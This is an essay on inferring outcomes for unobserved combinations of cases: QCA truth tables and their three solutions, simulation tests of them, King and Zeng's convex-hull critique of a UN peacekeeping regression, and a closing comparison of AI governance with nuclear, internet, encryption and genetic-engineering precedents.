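The conservative solution just lists the two remaining successful combinations, which can't be shortened because they differ in both gender and class. It leaves out mhCE, the girls with every advantage, although eight of those nine girls moved up. It also oddly suggests that having no higher-class parent helps a girl. Glaesser says this solution typically errs by being too cautious, because it excludes combinations that turn out to have the outcome.

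The parsimonious solution makes the opposite error. None of the five remaining failures has a higher-class parent, and none is a girl with a higher recommendation, so C and mh can each be a term by itself. The resulting formula covers seven hidden rows that fell below the cut-off. Of the 30 pupils in those rows, 11 (37%) moved up, compared with 52% of all pupils. Four of the rows contain three pupils or fewer and are weak evidence by themselves, but the other three contain 22 pupils in total, of whom only eight moved up.

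For the intermediate solution, Glaesser expected a higher-class parent, a well-educated parent and a higher recommendation to help, and made no assumption about gender. Since girls in the row mhcE succeeded, girls who also had a higher-class parent should have succeeded too. This easy counterfactual fills the row mhCE and simplifies mhcE to mhE. The row mhCE can then be paired with MhCE, which removes gender from that term. The resulting formula is the same as the full-table formula.

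One correct assumption about one row was enough, but a wrong assumption makes the formula partly wrong too. Glaesser warns that readers cannot easily tell which parts of an intermediate solution come from data and which from assumptions.

### Nine girls and a cut-off

The result of the test depends on the nine girls in mhCE. If seven of them had moved up instead of eight, the share moving up would have been 0.78 and the row would have counted as a failure. The full table would then have given mhcE + MhCE, and the conservative solution would have matched it exactly. The intermediate solution would have been wrong about the only hidden row it covered.

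The cut-off matters as well, since MhCE lies exactly on it and MhcE just below. *ThSQCA* complains that researchers usually report results for a single threshold and leave any checks to an appendix. Its own software reruns an analysis at several. Doing the same by hand with the school table gives:

| Cut-off | Full table | Conservative | Intermediate | Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | hE | hcE + MhE | hE | h |
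| 0.80 | hCE + mhE | mhcE + MhCE | hCE + mhE | C + mh |
| 0.85 | mhE | mhcE | mhE | mh |

The intermediate solution matches the full table each time, so its success does not depend on the choice of 0.8, but the explanation of who moves up does. At 0.75, a higher recommendation and a well-educated parent are enough for any pupil. At 0.80, boys also need a higher-class parent, and at 0.85 the formula covers only girls.

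Glaesser obtained yet another result, h alone, from Coincidence Analysis (CNA) at a cut-off of 0.8. This seems to be partly because the two methods apply thresholds differently. QCA checks each row separately, and MhcE fails. CNA checks a condition across all the cases that have it. In the reduced table, 38 of the 47 pupils with a higher recommendation moved up, a proportion of 0.81, which meets the cut-off.

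### Expectations that few people would defend

Glaesser then gave the software expectations chosen partly because they were unlikely. Three of the results show how far the formula can move. Each analysis used only the expectation in the first column:

| What supposedly helps | Intermediate solution | Mistakes about hidden rows |
|---|---|---|
| Being male | mhcE + MhCE | Leaves out mhCE |
| Having lower-class and less educated parents | mhc + MhC | Leaves out mhCE, includes mhce and MhCe |
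| Having a Hauptschule recommendation | MCE + mhcE | Leaves out mhCE, includes MHCE |

The last formula implies that boys with well-educated, higher-class parents move up whatever their primary school recommended. Eight boys had such parents and a Hauptschule recommendation, and only three of them moved up.

A researcher who had only the reduced table could not discover these mistakes. All the formulas cover the same 30 pupils in that table, 25 of whom moved up, so they fit equally well. The same holds for any formula between the conservative and parsimonious solutions, because the extra rows it covers contain no pupils. The researcher would need knowledge from outside the table to see that the expectations are implausible.

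Glaesser suggests that researchers who know little about their subject also run the analysis with expectations they think are wrong. Comparing the resulting formulas gives them an idea of how much their conclusion depends on their assumptions. In the school table, for example, every formula based on a plausible or implausible expectation has m and h together in one term and C in the other, but E appears in only some of the formulas.

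### Why the intermediate solution did well

The school test scores a formula by whether it matches the full table. Other standards give other rankings. If we treat the full-table formula as the truth, the three solutions score as follows:

| Standard | Conservative | Intermediate | Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every condition named is also in the true formula | no (c and M are not) | yes | yes |
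| Terms that cover only successful rows | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Such terms that also contain nothing redundant | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Hidden rows classified correctly | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

The last line treats a row that a formula doesn't cover as a predicted failure. This is a stricter test of the conservative solution than its algebra requires, but the conservative solution still does far better on that line than the parsimonious solution.

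Someone looking for causes could defend the parsimonious solution with the first line. C, m and h all appear in the true formula, in the right terms, so C + mh is incomplete but includes no false cause. Its omission of E is also understandable, because the only remaining pupils without a well-educated parent had a Hauptschule recommendation. The reduced table therefore contains no matched pair that could show the effect of parental education on pupils without that recommendation. Haesebrouck would call E ambiguous here, and the full table shows that it matters.

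The intermediate solution kept E because of the expectation that educated parents help, and research on schooling gives strong reasons for that expectation. Glaesser had also seen the full table, and notes that it bears out the expectations, so this was not a blind test. Someone choosing the expected direction of shaming's effect in fisheries disputes would have had much less evidence to use.

Even the expectation about parents was right only for some pupils. Among those with a higher recommendation, 82% of pupils with a well-educated parent moved up, against 47% of the rest. Among those with a Hauptschule recommendation, the figures were 26% and 33%. The expectation did no harm there because all those rows were far below the cut-off. The test shows that well-founded expectations can recover a missing outcome and how they do it, but one table is not enough to show how often they succeed.

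### Two simulations with opposite winners

Researchers can run as many tests as they want with simulations. Baumgartner and Thiem (2020), in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested*, argue that properly testing a method for finding causes requires artificial data. They invented a causal structure, generated error-free yes-or-no data from it, and checked whether QCA recovered the causes in different settings.

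Baumgartner and Thiem count a formula as correct if every causal claim it makes is true of the invented structure, even if it leaves causes out. If several formulas fit equally well, at least one must be correct. The parsimonious solution passed, and the conservative and intermediate solutions failed. Baumgartner and Thiem concluded that researchers looking for causes should immediately stop using the two that failed, particularly in public health and medicine. Thiem (2019) adds in *Beyond the Facts* that both often led to false causal conclusions even when the data were otherwise ideal.

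This standard suits a researcher who wants to avoid naming false causes. A formula fails if it includes a single superfluous letter but not if it omits a necessary one, so short formulas do better. In the school table, the conservative solution would fail because it includes c and M, while C + mh would pass even though it is wrong about seven hidden rows.

Dușa used the same invented structure, again with error-free data and missing combinations, but judged solutions by robust sufficiency, which means roughly that a combination guarantees the outcome. The intermediate solution came out best. *Missing nurses cause missed care*, a study of Austrian hospitals, cites the finding that a proper intermediate solution is better than the parsimonious one at recovering a known causal structure.

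Baumgartner objects that it is unclear what this test measured, since Dușa's own definition favours the parsimonious solution. The simulations behind the 2020 result and the reply also both used one causal structure and data without errors, so they give little idea of how the solutions perform in general.

### A thousand invented structures

Baumgartner ran a much broader comparison in 2021. A computer drew 1,000 causal structures at random, each with five possible conditions and one outcome. Some were simple and others complex, with one to three separate routes to the outcome. For each structure, the complete data had 32 different cases. The computer then made the data worse in three ways:

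- It removed 2, 9 or 16 of the 32 cases at random.
- It added between 10 and 100 copies of the remaining cases, so that some combinations became more common than others.
- It left the data clean or replaced 5% or 15% of the cases with ones that contradicted the structure.

A parallel set of trials used graded data with small or large random distortions. In all, there were 15,000 data sets, each analysed with QCA at three consistency thresholds.

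Baumgartner produced two intermediate solutions, one using the true direction of every condition and the other assuming that every condition helps when present. As a further comparison, he scored the successful truth-table rows without shortening them. The score is the share of a formula's terms that are correct, and he used two standards of correctness. Under the looser one, a term is correct if the outcome always follows it in the complete, error-free data. The stricter one also requires that no condition can be removed from the term without losing this guarantee.

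For the yes-or-no data, the average scores were:

| Standard and data | Unshortened rows | Conservative | Intermediate, true directions | Intermediate, all conditions help | Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, all trials | 88% | 83% | 63–83% | 63–83% | 63% |
| Stricter, no errors | 0% | 28% | 60% | 58% | 75% |
| Stricter, 2 of 32 cases missing | 0% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% |

The ranking reverses between the two standards. Longer terms are safer because they cover fewer cases, and the unshortened rows are the longest terms. But in these trials the rows always contain a redundant condition, so they score zero under the stricter standard. The intermediate solution does not come first under either standard. Baumgartner concludes that researchers who want reliable recipes for an outcome should use the rows or the conservative solution, and that those who want recipes without redundant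 conditions should use the parsimonious solution, but only if their data are very good.

That proviso excludes much real research. When the yes-or-no data contained any errors, only 20% of the parsimonious solution's terms met the stricter standard. With half the cases missing, 15% errors and a threshold of 0.75, the share was 7%. At the same threshold, but with at most 9 of the 32 cases missing and little noise, 71% of the terms were correct across both kinds of data.

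The true directions improved the intermediate solution by only one or two percentage points, which is surprising because wrong directions changed the formula a great deal in the school table. One possible reason is that a condition with no effect has no direction, so the software keeps its letter in the formula even when the researcher's expectations are perfect. In an example from the same study, the true cause is cD, but the intermediate solution is AcD + cDF, which keeps the irrelevant condition F. Both terms reliably produce the outcome, but neither passes the stricter standard.

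An anonymous reviewer objected that the scores favour the parsimonious solution because it has fewer terms. Baumgartner replies that formulas with more terms also have more chances to be right, and that the score is the share of terms that are correct. This is a fair answer for a researcher deciding whether to trust a particular term, but less helpful for one who wants to explain most of the cases, since a formula with one correct term scores 100% even if it leaves out every other route to the outcome. The scores also exclude analyses that returned no formula.

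A bigger limitation is that the computer removed cases at random, while real gaps often arise because the conditions influence each other. The errors were random too. Baumgartner acknowledges that real errors may be biased and that the intermediate solution might do better in settings the trials did not cover. The later methods papers on his *Publications* page, up to 2025, are about CNA and measures of how good a formula is, and do not test QCA's three solutions again.

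### Uneven combinations and miscoded cases

Both school pupils and countries are spread unevenly over the possible combinations. *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Arel-Bundock 2022) examined how this unevenness affects the parsimonious solution, using the same causal structure as the 2020 test. That structure allows 16 kinds of case. The simulated samples ranged from 20 to 300 cases, and in some of them, some kinds of case were much more likely to appear than others. Up to three cases in each sample contradicted the structure, as a miscoded case might.

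Arel-Bundock scored wrongness, the share of the causal claims implied by a formula that are false, separately from completeness, the share of the true causal claims that the formula captures. A short formula that implies no false claims therefore still scores low on completeness if it omits many true ones. In about a quarter of the analyses, QCA returned several formulas, and Arel-Bundock counted only the best one. Researchers would do worse in practice because they don't know which formula is best.

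Even with error-free data, QCA was unlikely to find the complete structure from fewer than about 70 cases. When some combinations were more common than others, it typically needed more than 300. Most users have far fewer. Half of the 199 published QCA studies that Arel-Bundock collected had fewer than 63 cases. Stokke had ten fishing disputes, and the interwar data cover 18 countries.

Collecting more cases fills more rows but also creates more opportunities for mistakes, which is the double bind of the title. With a consistency threshold of 1, a single bad case in a sample of 300 made about 38% of the causal claims false, and three bad cases made more than 70% false. Adding good cases did not help, because at that threshold one exception disqualifies a combination however many other cases support it. A threshold of 0.75 tolerates one exception for every three cases that fit, so it helped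 considerably in large samples but less in small ones. With 20 good cases and one bad one, about 30% of the claims were still false.

These figures support Glaesser's caution about small rows. Excluding rows with fewer than ten pupils protects the analysis from a miscoded girl in mhCE, but it also discards the eight girls who moved up, who were the only direct evidence about that combination.

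## Distance from the data in estimates of what peacekeeping achieves

Most social scientists who compare countries use regression instead of QCA. A regression fits a formula to the observed cases and gives an estimate for any combination of conditions, even one that no one has observed. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng developed a test that shows when such an estimate goes beyond the data. They applied it to a prominent study of United Nations peacekeeping after civil wars by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis, who disputed both the test and the result.

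### The prediction for the empty cell

Take the welfare-state table again, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The simplest regression is additive, which means that each condition adds a fixed amount to the outcome whatever the other condition is:

G = a + bU + cL

Countries with weak unions and weak left parties lack a generous welfare state, so a = 0. Countries with strong unions alone also lack one, so b = 0. Countries with both have one, so c = 1. For the missing country, with strong left parties and weak unions, the formula gives a + c = 1, a generous welfare state. The three observed cells give the same number if we subtract the result for unions alone from the result for both and add the result for neither: 1 − 0 + 0 = 1.

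The parsimonious solution, L → G, gives the same answer, but regression output does not list the empty rows that answer depends on. Here the output would show only a perfect fit and an effect of zero for unions.

The assumption lies in a term that the formula lacks. An interaction term lets the effect of one condition depend on another:

G = a + bU + cL + dUL

The observed countries still give a = 0 and b = 0, but now require only that c + d = 1. If c is 1 and d is 0, left parties alone are enough. If c is 0 and d is 1, left parties achieve nothing without unions, and the prediction for the missing country is 0. Software cannot estimate c and d separately, because every country with strong left parties also has strong unions, which makes L and UL the same column of numbers. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, point out that omitting an interaction amounts to fixing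 it at zero, which is also an assumption.

### Inside and outside the hull

Suppose a researcher knows how much foreign aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three. Estimating the amount for two disasters is interpolation. That amount is probably not far outside the range of the known amounts, because a smooth curve has to pass through both known points. Estimating the amount for four disasters is extrapolation, which is much less certain because the curve could keep rising, level off or fall.

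With several conditions, it is harder to tell interpolation from extrapolation. King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), distinguish them using the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the observed points. If the points were nails in a board, the hull would be a rubber band stretched around them. A question about a point inside the hull requires interpolation, and a question about a point outside it requires extrapolation.

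The welfare-state table has only four possible points, the corners of a square. Three are occupied: neither condition, strong unions alone, and both. The convex hull of these three points contains every weighted average of them with no negative weights. It is a triangle that leaves out the fourth corner, strong left parties without strong unions. An average with a union score of 0 can use only the countries with weak unions, and those also have weak left parties, so its left-party score must be 0 too.

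The same reasoning applies to any truth table with yes-or-no conditions, because no corner is an average of other corners. Every assumption about an empty row is therefore an extrapolation, even when it is an easy counterfactual. Regression data usually include finer measurements, such as income or the length of a war, so an unobserved combination may still lie inside the hull.

Researchers had long known the idea but rarely used it with more than two or three variables, because working out the hull takes too much computing. King and Zeng avoid that step with a program that checks only whether suitable weights exist, which takes seconds.

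### Why distance matters

A point just outside the hull may be less of a problem than one far outside, so King and Zeng also measure distance. They adapt a formula by the statistician John Gower. For each of K variables, take the difference between two cases and divide it by that variable's range in the data, then average the results:

distance = (1/K) × the sum of (difference ÷ range)

With yes-or-no conditions, the distance between two cases is the share of conditions on which they differ. The missing welfare state is 0.5 from the countries with both conditions and 0.5 from those with neither. As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count an observed case as near the counterfactual if the distance between them is less than roughly the average distance between pairs of cases in the data.

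They also prove why distance matters. Imagine two formulas that fit the data about equally well and so give nearly the same prediction at a point in the middle of the data. Suppose the first never rises or falls faster than s per unit of distance, and the second never faster than t. Then at any other point,

gap between the two predictions ≤ (s + t) × distance from the data

If both limits are 3, the predictions can differ by up to 12 at a distance of 2, and by up to 60 at a distance of 10. These are maximums, so two formulas may still agree far from the data. But researchers have no basis in the data for expecting agreement, and they cannot use the data to tell which formula is right if the two disagree. King and Zeng call this problem model dependence. Ordinary confidence intervals do not reveal it, because researchers calculate them as if the chosen formula were correct.

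Large samples don't prevent this problem either. King and Zeng took 5,814 observations, each of one country in one year, and imagined every full democracy as an autocracy and every autocracy as a full democracy, with all else unchanged. Only 28% of these counterfactuals were inside the convex hull of the data, including 53% of the democracies turned into autocracies and 18% of the autocracies turned into democracies. A democratic Hungary in 1989 was inside the hull, with about a quarter of the data nearby, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside because no autocracy resembled Canada closely enough.

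### Seven missions and 122 wars

Doyle and Sambanis (2000) compiled data on 124 civil wars since 1945 to find out what helps peace last. Their main finding about the UN concerned multidimensional missions, which have extensive civilian tasks such as rebuilding the economy, reforming institutions and overseeing elections. In their regression on 122 of the wars, seven of which had such a mission, a mission multiplied the odds of success by 23. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a mission would raise a one-in-four chance of success to almost nine in ten.

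That estimate implies how each war would have turned out with a mission if it had none, or without a mission if it had one. King and Zeng reversed the mission variable for one war at a time, left everything else as it was, and found that none of the resulting 122 counterfactuals was inside the hull.

On average, only 1.3% of the observed wars, or fewer than two, were near a counterfactual. One of these was the war the counterfactual was based on, because reversing one yes-or-no variable out of 11 moves a war by 1/11, or about 0.09, and the cut-off for "near" was 0.11. The average counterfactual therefore had less than one other war near it. The wars as they really happened had more than 12 times as much of the data nearby.

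One variable explains much of this. All seven missions went to countries where the parties had signed a peace treaty, but only about 20% of the other wars had a treaty. In round numbers:

| Multidimensional mission | Peace treaty | Wars |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 7 |
| no | yes | about 23 |
| no | no | about 92 |
| yes | no | 0 |

This is the same problem as in the welfare-state table. An additive regression will still estimate a success rate for a mission without a treaty, but the data cannot show whether missions work only when there is a treaty.

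### One added interaction

To show why this mattered, King and Zeng changed the original regression only by letting the effect of a mission depend on how long the war had lasted. Doyle and Sambanis had described peacebuilding as an interaction between hostility, local capacities and international help, so their theory gave no reason to rule this out.

The two regressions gave nearly identical predictions for the wars as they happened, apart from six. Their predictions for the counterfactuals had almost nothing in common. Where the original gave a war an even chance of success, the new one gave chances from close to 0 to close to 1. The published coefficients show how the estimated effect changed:

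| Length of the war | Odds multiplied by, original regression | Odds multiplied by, with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 23 | 1.6 |
| 20 months | 23 | 2.7 |
| 5 years | 23 | 12 |
| 10 years | 23 | about 110 |

The original and modified regressions agree only for wars of about six and a half years. In the original, a mission raises the probability of success most after the shortest wars, while in the modified one it has almost no effect after them. A UN official deciding where to send the next mission would reach opposite conclusions depending on which regression they used.

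King and Zeng do not claim that the modified regression is right, and the evidence for it is mixed. The usual test of the added term gives a p-value of 0.001, which looks decisive. But the log-likelihood, a measure of overall fit, improves only from −45.6 to −44.9, and an irrelevant term would improve it by at least that much more than one time in five. With seven missions, neither test is very reliable. The mixed evidence supports their argument better than clear evidence for the modified regression would have, because it means we cannot tell from the data which estimate to believe.

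### Sambanis and Doyle's reply

Sambanis and Doyle (2007) replied in *No Easy Choices*, which King and Zeng quote and contest point by point in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*. By King and Zeng's account, Sambanis and Doyle argued that their own regression fitted better, that the added interaction was not significant, and that the two versions did not have opposite implications for policy. The first two points don't help their case much, because a slightly better fit to the observed wars is little evidence about wars so unlike them. The third is hard to reconcile with the estimates for short wars.

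Their criticism of the hull test is stronger. They argued that with 122 observations and 11 variables, no counterfactual would ever be inside the hull. King and Zeng answered with an invented data set of the same size, also with seven missions, in which every counterfactual is inside. This refutes the claim mathematically, but the invented data contain only two kinds of war, each occurring both with and without a mission. King and Zeng also used a real survey experiment on attitudes to trade. The hull contained 98.7% of the counterfactuals in the full data and 78.7% in a random sample of 122 people. So small samples can pass the test, at least when treatment is assigned at random.

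Even so, the peacekeeping data could hardly have passed the convex hull test. The counterfactual for a war without a mission can lie inside the hull only if some weighted average of the seven wars with missions matches that war on ten other variables. Because the weights must add up to one, a researcher can choose only six of them freely to match all ten variables at once.

One of those ten, the square of the number of factions in the war, makes the test stricter still. The R Project's *Factual Replication Data from King and Zeng 2006b* lists it alongside the number itself. Averaging a war with two factions and one with four gives three factions, but the average of the squares is 10, not 9, so only wars with exactly three factions can match a three-faction war on both. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng advise against adding squared terms unless the researcher knows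 they belong, because this can make a counterfactual look like an extrapolation when it is not.

The count of zero out of 122 therefore makes these wars look more isolated than they are. But the treaty variable alone puts about 92 of the counterfactuals, three-quarters of the total, outside the hull, and they would stay outside it however the factions variable was changed.

The dispute continued in another journal, where Sambanis and a new co-author, Michaelides, proposed different measures of model dependence. King and Zeng (2009) replied in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that these measures depend on assumptions that observational data cannot test. They accepted that their own measures may be too conservative if those assumptions are correct.

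Sambanis and Doyle also stood by their conclusions because they had visited the countries, talked to policymakers and studied how the UN works. King and Zeng take no position on whether that evidence outweighs the weakness of the regression. The evidence might do so, for instance by showing how a particular mission kept an election from collapsing, but it would not support a figure as exact as 23.

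### The need for overlap

Statisticians have a general name for what the peacekeeping data lack. Positivity, also called overlap or common support, means that every kind of case has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. If D = 1 stands for treatment and Z for all the conditions that a researcher needs to hold constant, the requirement is

0 < P(D = 1 given Z) < 1

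In the treaty table, no war without a treaty had a mission. Epidemiologists call such a gap random if the missing cases could occur but happen to be absent from the sample, and structural if they cannot occur. This gap looks closer to structural. A mission that oversees elections and reforms institutions needs the former enemies to cooperate, and a treaty is the usual sign that they will. If so, the question of what a mission would have achieved without a treaty is about a policy that the UN would be unlikely to try.

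A common way to check for overlap is to estimate each case's probability of treatment, known as the propensity score, and compare treated and untreated cases on that score. King and Zeng object that this is circular, because the estimated score comes from a model that researchers can check only after removing the cases with no counterpart, which the score was supposed to identify.

When overlap fails, a researcher can either extrapolate with a model, which King and Zeng describe as standard practice in political science, or drop the cases without counterparts, as is usual in medicine. Dropping the wars without treaties would leave about 30 wars and narrow the question to what a mission adds once the parties have signed. That question is sensible, but none of those wars passes the full hull test either.

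Another of their suggestions is to study the combined effect of changing two variables when one is partly a consequence of the other. This may suit peacekeeping, because the UN often helps to negotiate the treaty that its mission later oversees. About 92 wars had neither a treaty nor a mission and seven had both, so the data provide some evidence about the combined effect of the two, but they cannot show how much of it is due to the mission.

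### What the hull test misses

A counterfactual can be inside the hull and still far from any data. If all the democracies in a sample were either very rich or very poor, a middle-income democracy would lie in the empty space between them. King and Zeng consider such cases rare and recommend the distance measure as a second check.

A more serious limit is that both checks cover only the conditions that someone has measured. Adding a variable can move a counterfactual out of the hull but never into it, so a researcher with fewer variables passes more easily. Sambanis and Doyle also noted this, saying that dropping variables was the easiest way to satisfy the test. King and Zeng reply that leaving out a relevant variable would bias the estimate, which is true, but researchers can't include what nobody recorded. In the democracy data, an autocratic Poland in 1990 is inside the hull. The other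 variables are trade, infant mortality, the size of the military, population density and the effectiveness of the legislature. None of them records that Poland had just left Soviet control. If one did, the autocracies that resemble Poland on the existing variables might look very different from it.

Unmeasured conditions can also bias estimates when countries with and without missions overlap perfectly on the measured conditions. If the UN avoids wars that its diplomats privately think are hopeless, countries with missions will do better even if the missions achieve nothing.

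Finally, neither check uses theory. James Morrow, another commentator on the 2007 article, recalled a college friend who wondered what the world would look like if light travelled at 30 miles per hour. No data set includes anything close to that case, but physicists can work out an answer from the theory of relativity. Directional expectations are a much weaker kind of theory, but researchers use them in the same way to infer the outcome for an empty row of a truth table.

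King and Zeng's measure uses only the conditions, not the outcomes, so it can give an easy counterfactual and a difficult one the same distance from the nearest observed row. In the fishing agreements, successful shaming is an easy counterfactual in the empty row ACsir and a difficult one in the empty row acsir. Both rows differ in a single condition from Acsir, where shaming succeeded twice, so both are 0.2 away from it. Each also has one other observed row at that distance, which for ACsir is ACSir, another success, and for acsir is acsIr, where both attempts failed.

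## AI compared with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering

Doyle and Sambanis could compare civil wars with other civil wars, but people who want rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have no earlier AI to compare it with, so they look to other technologies. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites for signs of weapons work. His suggestion is an inference about an unobserved case, because it assumes that what worked for nuclear technology would also work for AI. The strength of the inference depends on which conditions the two share. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, codes some of these conditions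 for nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and contains something close to a truth table.

### Four technologies and seven features

Vermeer chose these four technologies mainly because influential people already wanted to draw on their history. Altman's proposal draws on nuclear technology. A joint statement published by Mozilla in 2023 called for openness and broad access to AI, much as the internet's designers had favoured open sharing. Others asked for a pause in some AI research, as biologists had once paused experiments in genetic engineering. Vermeer also wanted technologies that differed from one another, and these do. But several were chosen because someone thought they resembled AI, so it is unsurprising to find that they do.

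His table has four features. "Dual use" means that a technology has both civilian and military uses.

| Technology | Safety or security risk (R) | Dual use (D) | High barriers to developing it (B) | Physical assets to control (P) | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | yes | yes | yes | yes | RDBP |
| Internet | no | yes | falling over time | yes | rDBP, later rDbP |
| Encryption | yes | yes | no | no | RDbp |
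| Genetic engineering | yes | no | no | yes | RdbP |

Some entries could reasonably be coded either way. The internet and encryption both consist largely of software and know-how, and both need hardware to run on, yet Vermeer codes only the internet as having physical assets that governments can control. He codes genetic engineering as not dual use because he is considering the research of the 1970s and the later editing of human embryos, and deliberately leaves out biological weapons. A researcher who included them would change the combination to RDbP.

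Vermeer's summary names seven ways in which the technologies vary. Three of these are in the table: the resources needed to compete, the risks and the physical assets. His chapters describe the other four roughly as follows:

| Technology | Main use | Agreement on the risk | Shared interests | Who governed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | public | strong | avoiding nuclear war | governments, by treaty |
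| Internet | private, after public funding | few risks foreseen at the start | engineers who shared their work openly | private standards bodies |
| Encryption | public, then increasingly private | present around 1979, later lost | security agencies and businesses at odds | government, with growing resistance |
| Genetic engineering | research and medicine | strong in the 1970s, weaker on remedies later | a small research community, later a larger and more divided one | scientists, with trusted public bodies |

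Resources, risks and physical assets are features of the technology, and its main use is loosely one too. Agreement and shared interests are features of the people involved, and good governance can create them. In Vermeer's summary, the seventh feature is whether public or private governance suits the technology better. That is a conclusion drawn from the comparison, so a researcher can't also use it as a condition to explain why governance succeeded.

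### What counts as success

A truth table needs a single outcome, and these four histories don't share one. For nuclear technology, success meant that few countries obtained weapons. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten ever have, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. For the internet, success meant that it spread. The US government wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, and geneticists wanted to continue their research safely.

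Vermeer defines only failure, as a widely regretted outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. The end of American export controls on encryption fits this definition poorly, because court cases and legislation did much to end them. Suppose instead that governance succeeds when the people in charge largely get what they wanted. On that looser definition, encryption and genetic engineering each supply both a success and a failure:

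| Episode | Features of the technology | Agreement on norms | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons | RDBP | yes | mostly |
| Open development of the internet | rDbP | yes | yes |
| Review of encryption research, from 1979 | RDbp | yes | yes, for a time |
| Export controls on encryption, 1990s | RDbp | no | no |
| Pause and safety rules for DNA research, 1970s | RdbP | yes | yes |
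| Limits on editing human embryos, 2018 | RdbP | weak | no |

In 1979 the US National Security Agency began discussing encryption openly with academics, who came to accept that some review of their research was legitimate. The agreement broke down as banks and online shops began to need strong encryption. In genetics, researchers everywhere observed a voluntary pause until a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists agreed on safety rules. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies from edited embryos, in breach of his country's regulations.

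The two encryption episodes have the same four features but different outcomes, and so do the two genetics episodes. Those features alone therefore cannot explain success. Agreement on norms matches the outcomes of all six episodes, and Vermeer makes it the first of his three themes. But the paired episodes also differ in other ways. Demand for encryption had grown enormously by the 1990s, and editing embryos raised harder ethical questions and involved more people and money than the earlier research. Agreement is also hard to judge in hindsight, because much of the disagreement about embryos that Vermeer describes came after the babies were born, and agreement is easier to see in a group whose rules held than in one whose rules collapsed.

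### Whether AI's row is empty

Vermeer's table has no column for AI. He limits his report to generative AI, which produces text or images, and considers three ways it might develop.

In the first scenario, AI poses serious risks, has both military and civilian uses, takes substantial resources to build and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Nuclear technology has the same combination, RDBP, and Vermeer thinks parts of nuclear governance might be useful for AI. In the second, AI poses minimal risks, and he suggests the internet as a model. In the third, AI is risky but has few barriers to entry. Four combinations fit that description, including those of encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer prefers genetic engineering as a model because the encryption controls went badly.

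So AI's row is not empty in the first scenario, but the match is loose. Vermeer admits in a footnote that automated vehicles could fit the same description, and few people would want inspectors to treat cars like nuclear reactors.

An empty row for AI would have proved little, because most rows are empty. Four yes-or-no features make 16 combinations, and the four technologies fill four of them, or five if the early and later internet are counted separately. Seven features make 128 combinations, and four technologies can fill at most four. If a technology's seven features were set at random, it would have at least a 31 in 32 chance of falling in an empty row. Even with four features, no two of Vermeer's technologies share a row, so each is unprecedented when compared with the other three.

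An empty row becomes important when the known cases point in opposite directions. AI may have such a row. A trained AI model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. Vermeer thinks the security risks of encryption were probably smaller than those people now fear from AI. Two features then give this table:

| Could cause a catastrophe | Easy to copy | Example | Did controls on its spread hold? |
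|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | nuclear weapons | mostly |
| no | yes | encryption | no |
| yes | yes | a dangerous AI model with published weights | ? |

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that governments will control a technology if it is dangerous enough, but the history of encryption suggests that they cannot control what people can copy. These rules conflict in the last row, as the two findings about unions and left parties did for the missing welfare state. This conflict is a better reason to call AI new than a count of empty rows, because it shows that the precedents lead to different conclusions when a technology is both dangerous and easy to copy. The argument still assumes that an AI model people can copy could cause a catastrophe, which is disputed.

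### The entries in late 2026

The United States had already restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train AI when Vermeer's report appeared in August 2024. Chips are still the main physical asset that governments can control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan consider these export controls modest and of limited use. They point to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and estimate that the best publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. They conclude that controls can give defenders a little time to prepare but cannot keep a dangerous capability out of reach for long.

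This splits AI between two rows. A company's most advanced model, which is expensive to build and runs on chips that a government can track, belongs with nuclear technology in RDBP. An open-weight model that almost matches it costs little to obtain and leaves no comparable asset to control, so it belongs with encryption in RDbp. A developer can move a model from the first row to the second overnight by publishing its weights, but an owner of enriched uranium has no equivalent way to move nuclear technology.

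The American government has begun to exert more control over AI companies. In 2024, Vermeer wrote that public bodies did not yet lead AI governance in the United States. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026, there were rumours of licensing requirements and of an executive order under which companies would volunteer their models for testing before release. The government had also designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which they consider a worrying example of state control over what companies can share. They fear that such powers will keep growing unless the people who want them say what the limits would be.

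Agreement on risk has changed less. Vermeer contrasted AI researchers with the geneticists of the 1970s, who broadly agreed that their work carried meaningful risks. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that people may misuse AI, and they expect real danger for schools, hospitals and power grids that lack good defences against cyberattacks. But they wrote their essay in reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's risks justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on protecting those institutions and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The two sides accept some of the same risks but disagree on the remedy, as geneticists eventually did over embryos.

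| Entry for AI | 2024 | Late 2026 | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical assets to control | chips, but not weights or code | the same | no |
| Barriers to development | high for leading models | high for leading models, low for users of open weights a few months behind | not clearly, since open models already existed |
| Government power over releases | slight in the United States | growing, with its limits unsettled | yes, though by how much is unclear |
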